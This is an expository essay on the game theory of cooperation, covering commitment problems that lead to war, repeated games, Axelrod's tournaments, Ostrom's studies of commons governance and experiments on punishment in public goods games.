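A state whose power is declining has a different reason to attack. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. A has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance in the second period.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 150 | 30 |
| Peace without an enforcer | 100 to 120 | 80 to 100 |
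| A deal that both prefer to war | 155 | 45 |

War now gives A 150 (80% of 200, minus 10). If A waits, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 100. In the second period B could get 80 by fighting (90% of 100, minus 10), so it would leave A at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks.

The war wastes 20, and a deal that gave A 155 and B 45 would be better for both. Under that deal, A would take the whole 100 now, and B would pay it 55 out of the second period's prize. But by then A would gain nothing on average from a war, because its 10% chance of winning 100 would only cover the cost of fighting. B could keep the whole second prize, and A would have no good response. A can see this in advance, so it fights now, and B ends up with 30 instead of the 45 it would have received under a binding deal.

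Both sides have judged each other correctly, so inspectors who counted every weapon would only confirm that A was right to worry. In an assurance game, restraint is worthwhile for a side that is confident enough its rival will hold back. Here A, the declining side, can be quite sure that B has no wish to attack it and still prefer war. Fearon says the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later.

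Fearon found some of this fear in Berlin in 1914. German leaders expected Russia to become much stronger, and thought it would then push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon thinks the fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

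In Powell's general version of this logic, war follows if a rising side's power, measured by what it could get from fighting, grows by more in one period than war would destroy. In the example, B's power grows by 50, from 30 to 80, while war would destroy only 20. Powell showed that the same condition covers surprise attacks, because a state that decides to keep talking immediately shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first.

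### What an enforcer would add

B would gain 55 by breaking its promise, so an expected penalty of more than 55 in the second period would make the promise believable. If A and B both believed in the penalty, nobody would have to impose it. B would have good reason to want an enforcer that threatened it, because it would end up with 45 instead of 30. The enforcer would have to be able to punish B at its strongest, and A would have to be confident of that before B's rise.

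An enforcer who only banned war could keep A at peace on any terms with an expected penalty of just over 50 for attacking, but A would then get between 100 and 120, compared with 150 from fighting without the ban. The ban would help B at A's expense, and A might attack before it took effect. A declining power could reasonably resist an authority that only kept the peace but welcome one that also enforced payments.

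### Other ways to make peace credible

B might be able to keep the peace without an enforcer by slowing its own rise. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, B could get no more than 50 by fighting in the second period, so it could credibly promise A the other 50. Peace would then be worth up to 150 to A, as much as war. If B instead left A only what A could get by fighting, A's chance of winning would have to stay at 60% or more for peace to be worth as much to A as war.

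The speed of a shift in power matters for practical reasons too. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who observed that a rapid shift gives the declining state less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding. Goldstein expects AI to cause unusually fast shifts, so he proposes capping the growth of AI's capabilities.

One way for B to commit itself to peace is to cap its own strength, by limiting its army or giving up some of the industry behind it. B would gain from this if it prevented a war. The limit has to be visible and slow to reverse, or it is just another promise. Inspectors would help because they can check that B has not acquired the means to take what it might want in the second period, though they cannot guarantee what that will be.

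B could also pay in advance. If B gave A 55 now from its other wealth, A could take the first period's prize and B could keep the second. Both would get the same as in the deal, and neither would have to rely on a promise. This works only if B has 55 to give or can borrow it. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of "compensation". A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it before it grew stronger.

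A concession can make the problem worse if it gives an asset to the side whose future demands are feared. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. How much each concession shifts military power also matters. In Powell's model, where territory is a source of that power, states avoid war through a series of small concessions if each piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly. Land that changes the odds suddenly, such as a mountain pass, can cause a war. Even a small jump in the odds can be enough if the dissatisfied side sets the terms, but if the contented side sets them and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points.

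B could instead give A a hostage, as rulers once handed over their children. B would lose the hostage if it broke the deal, so it must value the hostage at more than 55. The hostage should be of little use to A, or A would be tempted to keep it even after B had paid, and B would be relying on A's promise. B must also be unable to take the hostage back by force once B is stronger. A hostage is a sanction by the parties, since A threatens a harm that goes beyond ending cooperation. Slowing down and paying in advance need no such threat, so a commitment problem does not by itself prove that peace requires coercion.

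### Trouble without a shift in power

Even if neither side is gaining on the other, peace can be too expensive to keep. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell worked out that if both sides care enough about the future, at least one of them prefers war when it would destroy less than they must keep spending on defence. For example, if the two sides spent 15% of their joint resources on arms every year, one side could prefer a war that permanently destroyed 10%.

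A government at home does not remove every commitment problem either. Powell considers a country whose rulers are more likely to stay in office if they win a war than if they settle. Suppose that it disputes a prize of 100 with another country, that each has an even chance of winning, and that war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Each country can expect 45 from war, so a peaceful split of 55 to 45 would leave the first country better off and the second no worse off. Suppose also that whichever faction rules the first country takes 80% of what the country gets, and that the present rulers have a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. They can expect 27.5 from the settlement and 33.3 from war, so they fight. The opposition can expect only 11.7 from war. It would do better to promise the rulers 35 of the 55 whoever held office, which would leave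 it 20, but once in power it would have no reason to keep the promise.

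## Can cooperation enforce itself when nobody is in charge?

The farmers on the lake chose only once whether to filter. Real farmers would choose every month, and a farmer who expects to face the same neighbours next month has something to lose by cheating them now. In such a repeated game, the farmers may be able to protect their pact without a king, because each can promise to filter for as long as everyone else does.

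### The lake, month after month

Suppose every farmer runs a filter until somebody stops, and then switches it off for good. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. If nobody stops, Steve earns $700 every month. If he disconnects his filter, he earns $999 in the first month and nothing after that.

Whether the extra $299 is worth it to Steve depends on how much he cares about later months. Economists measure this with a discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of a dollar due next month. If *d* is 0.9, he would accept 90 cents now in place of that dollar. Perhaps he is impatient, or there is a 10% chance that his farm will have closed by then.

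Keeping the pact is worth 700 + 700*d* + 700*d*² + ..., or 700/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 999. Keeping the pact is therefore at least as good as cheating if *d* is at least 299/999, about 0.30. Few business owners value next month's dollar at less than 30 cents.

The threat behind the pact is believable because nobody has to force the farmers to carry it out. Once the other 999 filters are off, a farmer who kept a filter running would lose $299 a month.

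This assumes that the neighbours notice within a month, but they might not, because Steve's waste costs each of them only $1 out of $700. If he can pollute unseen for a year, he earns $999 a month for twelve months before the pact collapses. He then keeps to the pact only if *d*¹² is at least 299/999, so *d* must be at least about 0.90.

| Months before the neighbours notice | Lowest discount factor that sustains the pact | Monthly chance of closure that a perfectly patient farmer could accept |
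|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 12 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 24 | 0.95 | 5% |

A farmer with a discount factor of 0.85 would keep the pact if cheating were detected within six months, but break it if detection took a year. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as goodwill. An inspector who visited monthly and published the results might be enough to save the lake, even without the power to fine anyone.

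Ordinary impatience is a smaller problem. At an interest rate of 10% a year, *d* is about 0.992, and Steve would profit from cheating only if he went unnoticed for more than twelve years. Pacts are in more danger when the farmers think the lake or their own business may not last.

The lake is one case of a general result. Game theorists call it the folk theorem, because they all knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. On the lake that minimum is $0, so everyone filtering can be an equilibrium. But so can an arrangement in which 600 farms filter and earn $300 each while 400 never filter and earn $600. A farmer in the first group would accept this if *d* were at least 0.50,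 because if he stopped filtering, the rest of the group would stop too and every farm would earn $0. Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks can persist for much the same reason.

Endless pollution is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The farmers are now in something like an assurance game, although one that needs little trust. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and a farmer expects the neighbours either all to follow grim trigger or all to pollute. Starting with the filter on is the better choice if they are more than about 5% likely to follow grim trigger. If they pollute, the farmer loses $299 once, while a pact that lasts is worth $7,000.

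### Axelrod's tournaments

So many equilibria are possible that the theory is little help in deciding how to play. To find better guidance, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He invited entries mainly from experts in game theory, received 14 programs, and added one that cooperated or defected at random. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

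Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The eight "nice" programs, which were never the first to defect, took the top eight places with averages of 472 or more. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

Tit for tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. The entrants had seen a detailed analysis of the first tournament, and this time they did not know how long each match would last.

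Tit for tat came first without outscoring a single opponent. It defects only after its opponent has, so it can at best draw a match. It won by earning good scores with many different partners, while aggressive programs did badly against one another and against programs that retaliated. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, retaliating at once, forgiving at once and being easy to understand. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, drew the wider lesson that egoists can cooperate without central authority, "provided the shadow of the future is long enough".

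### What later tournaments changed

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, though different random numbers could easily have produced another winner.

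Tit for tat also benefited from the programs it played against. They cooperated in 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants already knew of tit for tat's first victory and wrote programs to get along with it. When they added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came only 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, that tit for tat never won. Most of the top strategies in these larger tournaments had been trained by computer, and they tended to cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones.

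The rules of the contest also mattered. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman reanalysed the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). Tit for tat owed its lead over the other nice programs largely to two entries that Axelrod called kingmakers. It scored 597 against each of them, while the eighth-placed program scored 307 and 194. Rapoport and colleagues then split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and tested all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won only 11% of the time, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. The evidence for not defecting first is much stronger than the evidence for tit for tat in particular.

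Cooperative strategies need long enough matches to do well. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen entrants and found that strategies that mostly defect came to dominate once each round had about a 10% chance of being the last. With Axelrod's payoffs, two players who both use grim trigger can sustain cooperation until that chance reaches 50%. The thresholds differ because a cooperative equilibrium helps only players whose opponents also follow it, and many randomly chosen opponents don't.

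Tit for tat is also vulnerable to mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident, which is as likely to lead to constant defection as to restore cooperation. Over a very long match with rare mistakes, both players cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, both defect in a quarter, and only one defects in the remaining half. Each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves and tit for tat lost first place.

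The usual remedy is generosity, such as overlooking one defection in three. But other players can exploit generosity, and the right amount depends on the setting. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments and found that none did well in every type. They recommend being generous when mistakes are common and quick to retaliate when matches are short.

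In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that can extort an opponent. An extortioner can adjust its chance of cooperating so that, in the long run, its gain over the payoff for mutual defection is, say, three times its opponent's. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which raises the extortioner's payoff further. If this always worked, conditional restraint would often end in exploitation.

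However, if two extortioners each insist on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything. Tit for tat keeps scores level, so an extortioner gains nothing from it either. Glynatsi and colleagues found that extortionate strategies usually do poorly in tournaments because they try to exploit everyone and cannot return to cooperation with strong opponents. Extortion is more of a danger to someone who has only one partner and would lose too much by refusing.

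### A thousand players

All of these matches had two players, so each could retaliate without hurting anyone else, which a farmer on the lake cannot do.

Accidents are also much more dangerous in a large group. If each filter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month, two farms using grim trigger will usually cooperate for decades. With a thousand farms, there is a 63% chance that at least one filter will fail in the first month and end the pact. The farmers could agree to ignore up to ten idle filters, but then ten of them could pollute deliberately without ending the pact. Everyone would want to be among the ten, and once ten were polluting, the next real breakdown would end it.

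Repeated interaction therefore sustains cooperation better in small groups, as Hume thought, partly because members of large groups can make excuses. In a large group it is also harder to see who has cheated, to tell cheating from bad luck, and to direct the response at the cheat.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Carrying out the grim trigger threat would cost the farmers $700,000 a month, to deter a gain of $299. After Steve's breach, all thousand farmers would be better off if they forgave him and started again. If he expects them to forgive him, the threat won't stop him.

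A shorter punishment reduces the waste. If everyone pollutes for one month and then returns to filtering, the pact holds as long as *d* is at least 299/700, or about 0.43. But the farmers would still prefer to skip the month of punishment.

A better answer is a punishment that benefits the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma between two states described earlier, each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose that a state caught racing must hold back for one round while its rival races, after which both hold back again. The rival gets 5 in that round, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat gets 0 if it accepts. If it refuses and races, it gets 2 but faces the same punishment in the next round. Accepting is at least as good if the discount factor is 0.5 or more, and a state that patient would not have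 cheated.

That solution would not work for the lake, because if the other 999 farmers all polluted to punish Steve, they would ruin one another too. They would need to impose sanctions that fall on him alone.

### When everyone knows the last round

If everyone knows when the lake will close, nobody has a reason to filter in the final month, since there is no later cooperation to lose. And if everyone will pollute in the final month anyway, nobody has a reason to filter in the month before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so in theory cooperation never begins.

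In practice, cooperation usually breaks down near the end of a game whose length is known. Axelrod announced the 200 rounds of his first tournament in advance, and nice programs still filled the top eight places. Among the 195 strategies that Glynatsi and colleagues compared, two that cheat by counting the rounds and defecting in the last two ranked 14th and 15th in standard tournaments. Defecting at the end helped these strategies, but they did not defect from the beginning. People don't always defect from the beginning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sophisticated players in an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher around 1950 did not play the equilibrium of constant defection. Cooperation unravels completely only if each player is certain that the other will follow the reasoning back from the last round to the first, and a little doubt can make it sensible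 to cooperate until late in the game.

The safest remedy is to leave the end uncertain. Axelrod drew the match lengths for his second tournament from a distribution in which each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last. On the lake, a 5% monthly chance of closure would still leave a patient farmer with a discount factor of 0.95, far above the 0.30 needed to sustain the pact when neighbours notice quickly.

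### A prize that ends the game

Conditional restraint works only if the loss of future cooperation outweighs the immediate gain from cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a harsher version in which each player gains 1 from mutual cooperation and loses 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector takes 50 from the other player. The required discount factor is then 0.96, and it rises to 0.99 if a lone defector takes 200. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested seven versions of the game on people in the 1960s, and the version in which a lone defector takes 50 produced the least cooperation, at 26.8%.

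Patience can't sustain cooperation if the winner can prevent all retaliation. Fearon's gunslingers are in this position, and so are states that expect the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent military dominance.

The most promising reply is to split one large exchange into many small ones. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, when the payoff of a single prisoner's dilemma can be divided into small portions, it is usually worth making the dilemma a repeated game with an uncertain end. A fish farmer who is afraid to send a stranger $10,000 worth of fish can send $100 worth at a time and wait for each payment. The buyer can then steal at most $100, and would lose a useful supplier by doing so. Rival states could similarly disarm in small steps, each waiting to see the other complete a step before taking its next one.

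Dividing a deal into steps works only if no single step is decisive and each side can see what the other has done in time to respond. A buyer can't take fish that the farmer hasn't sent, but a state may be able to prepare a decisive advantage in secret and reveal it all at once. Division therefore suits many trades and some arms races, but it works poorly where a hidden project could succeed before anybody noticed it.

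### How far does repetition answer Alexander?

Artir's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, bases much of its case on repetition and argues that smart people especially would cooperate in repeated games. The folk theorem supports only part of this argument. Cooperation can be an equilibrium, but intelligent farmers can also be stuck in an equilibrium where everyone pollutes, because each correctly expects the others to keep polluting.

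His other point, that people are not wholly selfish, becomes stronger when the game repeats. In a single month, a farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents still gains by polluting. But if one breach would ruin the lake for good, the same farmer must also count the future losses of 999 neighbours. The discount factor needed to sustain the pact then falls from 0.30 to below 0.01, or from 0.90 to 0.66 if cheating takes a year to discover. A little concern for others can therefore do a lot to sustain the pact, provided each farmer believes that one breach would end it, which is hard to believe in a group of a thousand.

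Artir proposed solving the fish farm problem with a contract rather than relying on repetition or kindness. The contract would bind the farmers only if all of them signed it, and a court would enforce it with fines. Requiring every signature protects each farmer from being the only one to pay for a filter, but it also gives the last farmer to sign a veto. If Mike signed last, he could demand almost $700 a month from each of the other 999, who would otherwise earn nothing. Artir saw this problem and left it to the court to decide whether anyone had a right to pollute.

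He considered the court an ordinary service that a libertarian society would have anyway. Joining is voluntary under his scheme, but once the farmers have joined, the court is a central enforcer. His reply to Alexander is therefore convincing for small groups whose members deal with each other often and can see what the others are doing. For Alexander's example of a thousand farms, he recommended something close to Alexander's remedy, with a judge in place of a king. He also left the problem of a hostile superintelligence unsolved.

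### Players that can read each other

Players can sometimes make their cooperation conditional even if they meet only once. Suppose two people each write a computer program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both people submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither person could gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

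Programs that read each other's code before acting can respond to cheating before the cheat profits from it, so a known last round or a decisive prize does not matter. The simple version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a single extra space in one program's code would lead both to defect. More flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. In either case, each player has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that nobody can replace it afterwards. People and governments have no code for others to read, so they can only approximate this assurance with open records, inspections and commitments that are hard to reverse.

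### Voluntary or enforced?

Farmers who follow grim trigger have no ruler, and the only threat they face is that the others will stop running their filters. Each is free to leave the pact at any time. Their cooperation is voluntary in that sense, and it is what Axelrod meant by cooperation without central authority. But a selfish farmer keeps the filter running only because of what the neighbours would do otherwise, so in another sense the neighbours enforce the pact. People who say that cooperation needs no enforcement and people who say that it always does could therefore both cite this example.

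Voluntary enforcement can also be harsher than coercion. A king who caught every polluter could keep the lake clean with a fine of $300 a month. Under grim trigger, Steve's breach would cost him and each of his neighbours $700 a month for the rest of his career.

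## Do people share resources without a state, and must they punish?

A large pact like the one on the lake needs somebody to impose penalties that fall on the offender alone. The evidence on how people manage this comes from villages that share pastures, fisheries or canals, and from laboratory games in which strangers play for small sums of money.

### Hardin's remedy and Ostrom's answer

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all, where herdsmen keep adding cows for the same reason that the fish farmers turn off their filters. Hardin, an ecologist writing mainly about population growth, did not think appeals to conscience would be enough. He wrote that a bank robber treats the bank as a commons, and that nobody relies on the robber's sense of responsibility to stop him. Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected.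 One of his examples was taxes, which people grumble about but support.

The phrase doesn't specify who coerces whom. Taxes and laws against robbery suggest a state, and Hardin worried about how to keep its officials honest. But villagers who fine one another under rules they voted for are also coercing each other by agreement.

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) argued that a commons can survive without government control or private ownership, though many policy analysts had concluded that it needed one or the other. She compared other researchers' detailed case studies, based on long fieldwork, to learn why some groups had kept a shared resource productive for centuries while others had ruined theirs.

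### Water in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, get about ten inches of rain a year and depend on canals from the river Turia. Eighty-four farmers who used two of these canals met in a monastery in 1435 to write down how they would share the water, maintain the canals, elect officials and fine rule-breakers. Some of their rules were already two centuries old.

In most years water is short but not desperately so, and it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer may take as much as he needs on his turn, provided he wastes none. If he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the farms whose crops are in most danger go first.

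The next farmer in line usually waits near the canal, where he can see whether the farmer before him is taking too long. Ditch-riders also patrol each canal. They work for its syndic, a farmer whom the others elect to run it. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral, without lawyers and in front of onlookers, and settle disputes on the spot.

Surviving records from Castellón, a nearby district with similar rules, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and the others were mostly acts that harmed somebody else, such as flooding a road. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The roughly 200 recorded thefts were 0.8% of those chances. The guards must have missed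 some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, farmers passed up about 97% of their chances to steal.

The fines actually charged were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. In a dry month, stolen water could save a crop. The king of the lake needed an expected fine of more than $299 to outweigh a polluter's gain, and Castellón's fines were too small to have worked that way.

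Ostrom explained this with an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi had developed about why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers are willing to pay if they believe that others are paying too, because nobody wants to be the sucker. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance because people choose to comply, but anyone caught not complying will face coercion. A small fine shows the offender that the guards are watching, and so would probably catch his neighbours too. It also avoids making an enemy of an honest farmer who broke the rules once during a bad week. On this account, the farmers restrained themselves as long as they believed others were doing the same, and the guards let them know whether others were.

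That may understate the threat. A farmer caught stealing lost standing among people he would live beside for the rest of his life, and medieval farmers in Valencia were ready to fight over water. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom also studied, the harsher penalties were explicit. Villagers shared forests and meadows that were closed for much of the year, and most villages hired mounted "detectives" to look for intruders. A first offender might only have to give the detective some cash and sake. Worse offenders forfeited their harvest and had to pay a fine to get their tools and horses back, and the village could shun or banish the worst.

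The villages could also be lenient when a rule was at fault. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles in a forest that had not yet opened. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village fined them, but let them pay by donating to the school.

### Too many nets in Mawelle

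The roughly 300 fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, also had good rules, but the rules did not save them. They caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long. Only two nets fitted in the water at once, and the best catches came at dawn and on the harbour side, so the fishers rotated all the nets through the best times and places. An anthropologist who spent two years there saw three murders and seventeen other serious assaults, but no disputes about whose turn it was.

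Their problem was the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a share gave its owner 1/160 of the year's catch. If he left it to two sons, each would get 1/320. A son who helped to build a new net instead would get 1/168, nearly twice as much, but every existing share would lose about 5% of its value. As on the lake, most of the loss fell on people other than the one who gained. Once there were 108 nets, a share gave its owner less than a fifth of the portion it had with 20.

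In 1933 the government limited the nets to the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce the limit. Prices rose after a new road made it easier to sell fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Fishers repeatedly petitioned the government to limit the number of nets. In 1946 an official agreed to cap the number at 77, and the village added only seven more nets over the next two decades.

Then an entrepreneur named David Mahattea appealed to the local member of parliament for more nets. A district official objected that there were too many already, but he eventually registered Mahattea's nets, and after a rival faction got its own politician elected, the total of new nets reached 24. The other fishers kept the new nets out with the help of a family that owned shares in both net 84, the last of the old ones, and net 1. The family skipped its turn with net 84 and launched net 1, which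 restarted the sequence before any new net could enter. When the fishers tried this again in 1966, a brawl broke out at sea. Three jeep-loads of armed police arrived, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns.

Ostrom blamed the failure in Mawelle on a government that would neither enforce a limit on nets nor let the villagers enforce one. That seems right about 1966, when the police effectively forced the village to overinvest in nets. But the fishers had asked the government for help, and the number of nets grew much more slowly after an official agreed to help. So the case is as much about people who wanted a central enforcer and got a bad one as it is about people managing better alone.

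### What the lasting arrangements had in common

Ostrom drew eight design principles from the groups whose arrangements had lasted. The table sets Valencia beside Mawelle in its years of decline.

| Principle | In Valencia | Met in Mawelle? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Only land classed as irrigated has a right to water | No |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Different rules for wet years, dry years and droughts | Yes |
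| Users can help change the rules | Farmers elect a syndic and a committee | No |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Neighbours and ditch-riders watch the canals | Yes |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Fines start very low | Yes |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | The Thursday court | No |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Farmers make and enforce their own rules | No |
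| Small groups nested in larger ones | Each canal runs itself, and syndics meet about common problems | No |

Monitoring and graduated penalties are two of Ostrom's eight design principles, and every group she classed as robust had both. She acknowledged that theorists such as Axelrod had shown how cooperation could last without an outside enforcer. But she pointed out that their models assume every player automatically knows what the others did, whereas real farmers have to spend resources to find out. She concluded that "reputation and shared norms are insufficient by themselves to produce stable cooperative behavior" over the long run, since groups that could have relied on them would not have spent so much on guards. Her evidence therefore suggests that people can share a resource without a state to run it, but that they need some form of enforcement.

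In these villages, sanctions by the parties are hard to separate from central enforcement. A syndic has power over every farmer on his canal, much like the King of the Lake. Unlike the King, he farms land on the same canal, and the farmers elect him and can replace him.

None of these groups lived entirely outside a state, either. Ostrom found that outside authorities played no part in enforcing the rules day to day. But groundwater users in California, another of her successful cases, relied on courts and state legislation to reach their settlements, and she described most of the successful arrangements as mixtures of public and private. Her largest case had about 15,000 users, all in one country. If a farmer in Valencia had raised an army against the users of other canals, the king of Spain would have intervened, but states have no comparable authority above them.

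Mawelle shows that monitors and penalties are not sufficient. Ostrom called her eight principles speculative and did not claim that all were necessary. She derived them from long-lasting groups, so those groups were bound to fit them. Comparing those groups with failed ones is a better test, but she had only a handful of failures. A failing group may also stop paying its guards, so a lack of monitoring could be a result of failure rather than its cause. Experiments can separate the two by giving some groups penalties and others none.

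### Talk, fines and both

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Groups of eight students shared a simulated commons. In the main version, each student had 25 tokens a round to put in a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token or in a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens in the pool, the pool paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, divided among the students in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

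The group gained most from the pool if it put in 36 tokens, which earned it $3.24 a round more than the safe investment. But a player who put in one more token reduced the return on everyone's tokens and bore only part of the loss. In equilibrium, eight selfish players put in eight tokens each, for a total of 64, and the group's gain shrinks to $1.28, about 40% of the maximum. Real groups whose members could not talk or punish each other did even worse.

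| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and agree to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once and decide against fines | 56% | 56% |

Nobody could enforce the promises players made when they talked, and a selfish player in a one-round game should ignore them. Even so, players who could only talk earned far more than players who could only fine each other. Without talking, players had no agreed rule for the fines to uphold. The fines used up about three-quarters of their gain, which left them worse off than players who could neither talk nor fine. Fines worked very well for groups that had first agreed on a plan and chosen the penalty themselves. However, only six groups had this choice, and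 the four that chose fines may have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found even stronger evidence that talk helps. Players could again punish each other, talk or do both, in a game where the benefit from each extra contribution was not constant. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, with or without talk, while talk with informal agreements did much better. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, similarly summarises the earlier experiments as showing that non-binding talk may be enough for people to manage a commons without an outside regulator.

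### People who pay to punish strangers

The best-known experiments on punishment use a public goods game instead of a shared pool. In Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's version, four players each had 20 tokens. For every token that someone put into a common project, all four received 0.4 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

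Without punishment, contributions in public goods games usually start at around half of the players' tokens and decline. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter added a second stage in which players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, contributions climbed close to the full 20 tokens.

Players in a lasting group may punish because they expect to benefit later. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed that motive by reshuffling 240 students every round so that nobody met the same person twice. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. About 84% of the players punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than average and fell on people who had contributed less. In the last round with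 punishment, 78% of the players contributed at least 15 tokens, while 59% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players said that free riders made them angry, which may explain why they paid to punish people they would never meet again.

People sometimes choose to join groups that can punish them. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 students choose every round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. About a third chose the first group at the start. By the end of 30 rounds, about 93% were in it and nearly all of them were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nothing. This comes close to Hardin's mutual coercion by agreement, since anyone could leave at the end of a round.

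All of these experiments had a central enforcer, because the experimenter's computer collected the fines that players imposed on each other. A player who was fined could not refuse to pay and usually could not find out who had imposed the fine. A state that wants to punish another for breaking a treaty has to collect the penalty itself, from a rival that knows who is punishing it.

### When punishment makes things worse

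Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with students in 16 cities and reported the results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). With punishment available, students in Boston and Copenhagen contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens contributed fewer than six and those in Riyadh and Istanbul about seven. Students in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves. Some of these punishers were probably taking revenge on people they suspected of punishing them earlier.

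Punishment of generous players was more common in countries where people tolerated tax evasion more and had less confidence in the rule of law. Peer punishment is therefore harder to treat as a substitute for a state. People may punish one another more sensibly where courts and police have already taught them what punishment is for, but a comparison of 16 groups of students cannot show whether the effective institutions or the sensible punishment came first.

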